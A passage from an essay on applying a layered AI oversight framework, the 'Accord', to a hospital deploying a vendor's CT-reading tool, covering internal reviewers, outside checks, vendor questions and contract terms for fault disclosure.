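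The Accord's four layers can be scaled down too. A hospital already has people who could fill the first two, and its board's quality committee could receive the reports. A radiologist from another hospital could do the outside check, and would cost far less than a team of researchers who stay for four months. She should be free to speak to any member of the night team without asking the clinical lead.

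Other parts don't transfer to a hospital. It can't inspect how the vendor trained the CT tool or withhold a new version from the whole market, though it can refuse to install one. It also has less need for elaborate limits on its executives, who would gain little from controlling a CT tool. If it ignores a warning, no journalist is likely to notice, so it can't count on the publicity that surrounded OpenAI's decision about Astra.

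Since the hospital depends on its vendor for so much, it should ask some of these questions before it buys, such as who approved this version of the tool and whether anyone on the vendor's safety staff objected. The vendor may refuse to answer, but the hospital can still insist on a contract that sets a deadline for telling it about serious faults found elsewhere, say three working days (an invented figure).
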